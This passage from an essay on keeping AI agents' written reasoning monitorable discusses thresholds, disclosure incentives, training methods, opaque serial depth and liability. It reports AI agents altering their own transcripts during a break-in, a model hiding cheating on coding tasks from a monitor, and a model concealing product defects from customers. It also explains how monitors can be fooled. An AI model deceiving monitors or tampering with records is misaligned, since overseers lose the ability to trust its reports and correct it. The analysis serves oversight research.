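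Uncertain cases could go to a reviewer after the task instead of interrupting it. Users would then have no reason to avoid the readable agent, which breaks the third link unless the reviewers help choose the agents. The drawback is delay, and the July break-in at Hugging Face gives some idea of how much delay is safe. In its report on the incident, quoted by Henry (2026) in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A review within a few hours might have been soon enough, but a weekly one would not. Even an hour is too long if an agent is about to delete a database, so operators should only delay reviews of work that they can undo.

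A monitor could settle some uncertain cases without a person by asking the agent follow-up questions. Guan and colleagues found that monitors do better when they can do this. Questioning the agent would probably take far less time than an engineer's review, although an agent with something to hide could answer with an invented excuse.

An operator could also give each agent its own threshold, so that both have the same false-alarm rate. This removes the first link by design. The table shows the possible downsides, using invented starting figures and assuming suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width.

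| Agent | Threshold | False alarms | Harmful tasks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Shared | 2% | 90% |
| Readable | Raised | 1% | 84% |
| Terse | Shared | 1% | 60% |
| Terse | Lowered | 2% | 70% |

Raising the readable agent's threshold means missing six more harmful tasks in every hundred. Lowering the terse agent's threshold catches ten more per hundred but doubles its false alarms. The operator would need about 2,300 harmless tasks per agent just to tell a 2% false-alarm rate from a 1% one, and both agents would have to do similar work. Separate thresholds would also reward an agent for often making alarming remarks during harmless work, because it would get a more lenient threshold and so more room to misbehave.

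None of these changes penalises an agent for leaving out its reasoning. A monitor could do that by sending every unexplained sensitive action to a reviewer. Suppose 5% of the terse agent's tasks include such an action and each review takes 10 minutes. That adds an average of 30 seconds per task, which is more than the terse agent's 23-second advantage in the earlier model. Reviewing a random fifth of those cases would add an average of only 6 seconds per task. Sending unexplained actions to a reviewer would catch more harm, but it would also delay harmless work by agents that wrote little because the task was easy.

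Schulz proposed testing what a model can do when it can't write out its reasoning. This would help operators decide when it matters that an agent has written none. Such an agent is not much of a threat if the model has no dangerous abilities without written reasoning, but if it has some, the operator has good reason to check what the agent did.

The record also has to be genuine, so an operator has to store transcripts where agents can't change them. Otherwise, a misbehaving agent could fill gaps in its transcript with innocent explanations. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July incident. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small, successful alterations.

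### What pilots gain from reporting mistakes

In aviation, people can benefit from disclosing their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United had warned its pilots, but TWA's pilots hadn't received the warning.

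The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the scheme in 1976. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA doesn't use them to punish anyone, except for accidents or crimes.

Reporting also protects pilots if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. The FAA can still record the violation, but it won't fine pilots or suspend their licences if the violation was accidental, they reported it within ten days, and they have had no other violation in the past five years. A pilot who makes a mistake therefore has a selfish reason to report it promptly.

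Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have filed around two million reports with NASA, which has used them to warn the aviation industry about hazards. After Denmark passed a law in 2001 to protect people who reported mistakes, its air traffic controllers filed many more reports. This suggests that protection encourages disclosure. It is harder to show that disclosure made flying safer, because aircraft and training also improved over the same decades. NASA also warns that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs.

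The nearest equivalent for an AI agent would be a rule that a disclosed temptation or mistake doesn't count against the agent if it resisted the temptation or corrected the mistake. The monitor would log agent A's remark about the slow test, confirm that A ran the test, and leave the remark out of the flag counts that developers use to compare models. OpenAI similarly compares written reasoning to unpunished private thought, but in the context of training.

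The exceptions would matter as much as they do in aviation. An agent that announces sabotage and carries it out should get no protection. The operator would still fix whatever caused an honest mistake.

But a pilot decides to file a report and has a career to protect, whereas an agent writes its reasoning mainly to get the task done. So the rewards would have to reach the people who build and choose agents. For example, an operator could let an agent take more actions without human approval if its explanations had consistently matched what it did. The readable agent would then interrupt its users less often.

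For a developer, the equivalent would be a lower penalty if it promptly reported an incident and handed over the agent's reasoning. American states already require developers to report safety incidents, but LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that these laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. The developer of an opaque agent could presumably comply by filing a report that explains very little.

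### Training models to write informative reasoning

Developers could also train models to write reasoning that helps monitors. One way is to reward a model whenever a monitor judges it correctly, but earlier attempts at this produced small and inconsistent gains. A model trained on a monitor's verdicts may also learn to fool that monitor.

Bakker and Anwar avoid this by leaving the monitor out of the training. They reward the *mutual information* between a model's reasoning and its answer, which is how much the reasoning tells a reader about the answer beyond what the prompt does. For each prompt, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an answer. The reward for each piece is

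*log (probability of its answer after this reasoning ÷ average probability of the same answer after all the pieces) ÷ length of the answer.*

Suppose a model writes eight pieces of reasoning about a multiple-choice question, and one of them leads to answer D. If D has an 80% chance after that piece and a 10% chance after each of the other seven, the average is 18.75%. The ratio of 80% to that average is about 4.3, so the reward is positive. If the reasoning is boilerplate and D has a 30% chance after every piece, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero.

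The researchers added two safeguards. They gave every piece of reasoning in the most informative quarter the same reward, so that training would focus on improving the rest. They also penalised the model if its answers after a given piece of reasoning differed too much from the original model's answers. Otherwise it could earn rewards by inventing a private code in which an innocent phrase stood for a particular answer.

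Researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The first was gpt-oss-120b after training for brevity, which had cut its typical reasoning on hard science questions from 681 tokens to 230. Its average score for clear and complete reasoning, as rated by another model from 0 to 4, had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The method recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings.

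The second was a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and hide the cheating from a reasoning monitor. Here the researchers measured the monitor's false alarms directly.

| Training | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that solve the task | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After, with the penalty for drifting | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
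| After, without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

With the penalty, the monitor caught much more of the cheating and raised few extra false alarms, though it still missed over 60% of the cheating. Without the penalty, it caught more but wrongly flagged a fifth of the attempts that involved no cheating. Two versions with a looser penalty had false-alarm rates of 12% and 15%.

Training for more informative reasoning can raise false alarms slightly or a lot, depending on how developers do it. The experiment doesn't show that the reasoning itself caused the extra false alarms, because the training also changed the model's behaviour. The starting false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since it comes from only three flags on 105 attempts.

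The third model was another version of gpt-oss-120b. Researchers had trained it on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers and warned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. It denied defects in 56% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 40% of those denials. After the new training, the model denied defects in 25% of conversations and the monitor caught 93% of the denials. The denial rate was still well above the original model's, which was less than 1%.

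The training didn't seem to make models less capable. The gpt-oss model's score on competition maths had fallen from 78% to 59% after it was trained for brevity, and it rose to 64% after this training. When the researchers applied the method to the original gpt-oss model, none of its scores on three tests fell by more than a percentage point.

The main drawback was length. At the stronger of two settings, the original model's reasoning on science questions grew from about 71 sentences to 115. The researchers then looked for passages that changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than ten percentage points. They found at least one in 45.5% of the longer pieces of reasoning, compared with 41.9% of the original ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the extra text may therefore have had little effect on the answers.

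The method can also reward reasoning that leaves out why the model chose its answer, which a monitor often needs to know. Mutual information measures how well the reasoning predicts the answer, and reasoning that ends "so the answer is D" predicts it very well, whatever led the model to choose D. A bank's agent could earn a high reward for writing that it will refuse a loan without mentioning that the applicant's postcode influenced the decision.

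The researchers tested the method mostly on models with deliberately created faults. They haven't shown that it works on faults that arise naturally in stronger agents, or that the gains last through further training.

Ordinary training can't be relied on to produce the same benefit, although reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers often improves monitorability early on without anyone aiming for it. To see when this happens, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models on different kinds of task and measured monitorability with the squared G-mean.

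The results depended heavily on the training data. In the first 300 steps, training on instruction-following tasks raised the score by 0.17, while training on science raised it by only 0.06. Training on maths raised it by 0.11, but the score then fell by 0.04 over the next 500 steps. For one of the models, training on science made its reasoning about code considerably harder to monitor. More capable models weren't reliably easier to monitor, and letting a model write more during training could limit its monitorability even when its performance improved.

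Developers may be able to add the benefit late in training. When Xiong and colleagues trained a model on other tasks first and then on following instructions, its best score was 0.64, compared with 0.54 for a version without the instruction-following training. But they attribute the gains mostly to the models giving less varied responses and paying more attention to the prompt. They didn't find that the models' answers depended more on their written reasoning. As with mutual information, a better score doesn't guarantee that the reasoning shows why a model acted as it did.

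### Limiting what a model can do without writing

Developers could also limit a model's *opaque serial depth*, the longest chain of computation it can perform without producing something a person can read. The model would then have to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, each of which needs the previous result, and a model can do 10 steps per token. It must write down at least nine intermediate results before it reaches the answer. If its designers loop its layers so that it can do 50 steps per token, it needs to write down only one.

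*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a way to measure this. The method breaks a network's calculations into simple operations on one or two numbers, then counts the longest chain of operations between one readable point and the next. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because the network can do four additions at once, then two, then one.

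Researchers estimate that the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models is at most 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. The true figures could be lower, since there may be a shorter way to do the same calculations. Working out such a limit by hand can take hours, so they released a calculator that takes seconds but gives limits about 28% higher.

The measure depends on what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave partly to judgement. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a Redwood Research paper, proposes a more specific rule. A model's text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand. The developer must also not have added outputs that have no meaning people can understand, such as internal numerical states, or changed the model to treat its text as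 another kind of data.

For a standard transformer, they give this approximation:

*depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ of the width + log₂ of the text length + 17).*

The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Running all the layers twice per token doubles this to 10,320. If the model instead took 1,000 reasoning steps in internal states before writing anything, the depth would be over five million.

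No open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, according to Sheffield and colleagues. A limit of twice that would leave room for ordinary growth while ruling out models that do most of their reasoning internally. The researchers want developers to track and report the depth of their models, but they don't propose a limit. Developers can calculate depth before training, when the design is still easy to change.

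OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that Astra's depth is less than twice GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's other recent models may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models.

A limit on depth would act on the fourth link by keeping the most opaque agents off the market. Developers could still release terse ones, because the depth measure is designed to exclude the effects of ordinary training. A model trained to write short or garbled reasoning therefore has the same depth as one that explains everything.

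### Who would pay the monitorability tax?

The monitorability tax that Guan and colleagues described was extra computing. The tax can also take the form of lost capability or a less efficient design for developers, and a higher token bill for customers. In the earlier example of moving a company's records, the readable agent cost $8 more per task.

That expense is justified only if it prevents enough harm. Suppose one task in 10,000 is harmful, and readable reasoning makes a monitor 30 percentage points more likely to catch it in time. The extra $8 is then worth paying only if a harmful task that isn't caught in time would do more than about $267,000 in damage.

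Better training could lower the tax. The shortened gpt-oss model regained 56% of its lost monitorability by giving up 20% of its savings in tokens. If the same proportions applied here, the buyer would pay $1.60 for an improvement of about 17 percentage points, and the harm would have to cost only about $95,000 for this to be worthwhile. The comparison is rough, because a monitor may not catch proportionately more harm when reasoning is rated as clearer.

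The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to treat monitorability as a key safety feature. It recommends that they run standard tests, publish the results alongside each model where appropriate, and use the scores when choosing data, training methods and architectures. For example, a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to follow. The Forum also prefers architectures that need written reasoning for long problems, at least until researchers can learn as much from a network's internal activity as from written reasoning.

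If developers used these scores when choosing which model to release, they would be less likely to pick a model just because it drew few flags. A model that gave the monitor little to read would draw few flags but also score poorly on monitorability. However, the Forum sets no minimum score and accepts that other considerations may override monitorability, so OpenAI's decision to release Astra despite its lower monitorability was consistent with the Forum's advice.

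Outsiders also need enough information to compare models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers publish four indicators and let third parties read their models' reasoning. Two of the indicators cover the quality of the reasoning, including whether it faithfully reflects what the model is doing, and two cover how well monitoring works. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none published all four. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share evidence about how their designs and training methods affect monitorability.

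A published score gives developers a reason to improve the score itself, perhaps by training a model to write tidy explanations that leave out what matters. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is reasoning in internal states instead of words) includes a related objection, that relying only on monitorability tests would make models seem safer than they are. It suggests combining the tests with an agreement on architecture. The agreement would complement the tests well, since training a model to write nicer text can't reduce its opaque depth.

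Competition makes voluntary measures fragile. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* describes a collective action problem in which no company wants to be the only one keeping its models' reasoning readable if this makes the models less efficient. Among other measures, it suggests that companies make voluntary commitments together, and argues that this could work if the loss of efficiency is fairly small. It also mentions that paraphrasing a model's reasoning back to it during training might keep the reasoning readable, because the model wouldn't come to rely on strange phrases.

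A tax of $1.60 on an $11 task might be low enough for such an agreement to last. But in some of the studies that Kahn cites, looped transformers matched standard ones with 90% less computing. If savings like that held up in the most advanced models, a company outside the agreement could do the same work at a tenth of the computing cost, and a voluntary commitment would be unlikely to last long.

### Making opacity a legal risk

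Buyers may also ignore harm to other people, so they might not accept even a low tax. Legal accountability could change this. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. They point to the summer's incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face and a false tip that one of Anthropic's agents sent to a police department.

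The argument builds on their earlier work. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws, because agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes such agents as refusing to follow illegal orders or use illegal methods, and discusses requiring this design for some uses.

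Readable reasoning could help enforce such a requirement. The law often treats an accident differently from a deliberate act, and an agent's reasoning, if accurate, might show which occurred when its actions alone do not.

Courts could discourage opacity by assuming the worst when a company can't explain what its agent did. In the earlier example of a refused loan, the bank with no record would then be in a weaker position than the bank whose agent had written an awkward sentence about the applicant's postcode. Companies would have a reason to choose readable agents, which would reverse the fifth link. This would go further than courts usually do, since they may assume the worst when someone destroys evidence, but not usually when the evidence never existed.

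Companies might respond by choosing agents whose records merely look innocent. Courts would therefore need evidence that an agent's reasoning predicts its actions, such as tests in which researchers change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too.

The workshop's participants also discussed the limits of liability, particularly for agents that governments use, and the danger of "perfect enforcement", where automated systems catch and punish every violation. If an agent's reasoning could expose its user to a penalty for every minor breach, users would have a strong reason to prefer an agent that didn't record its reasoning. A law that required readable reasoning might therefore have to protect people who disclose honest mistakes, as the FAA does for pilots.
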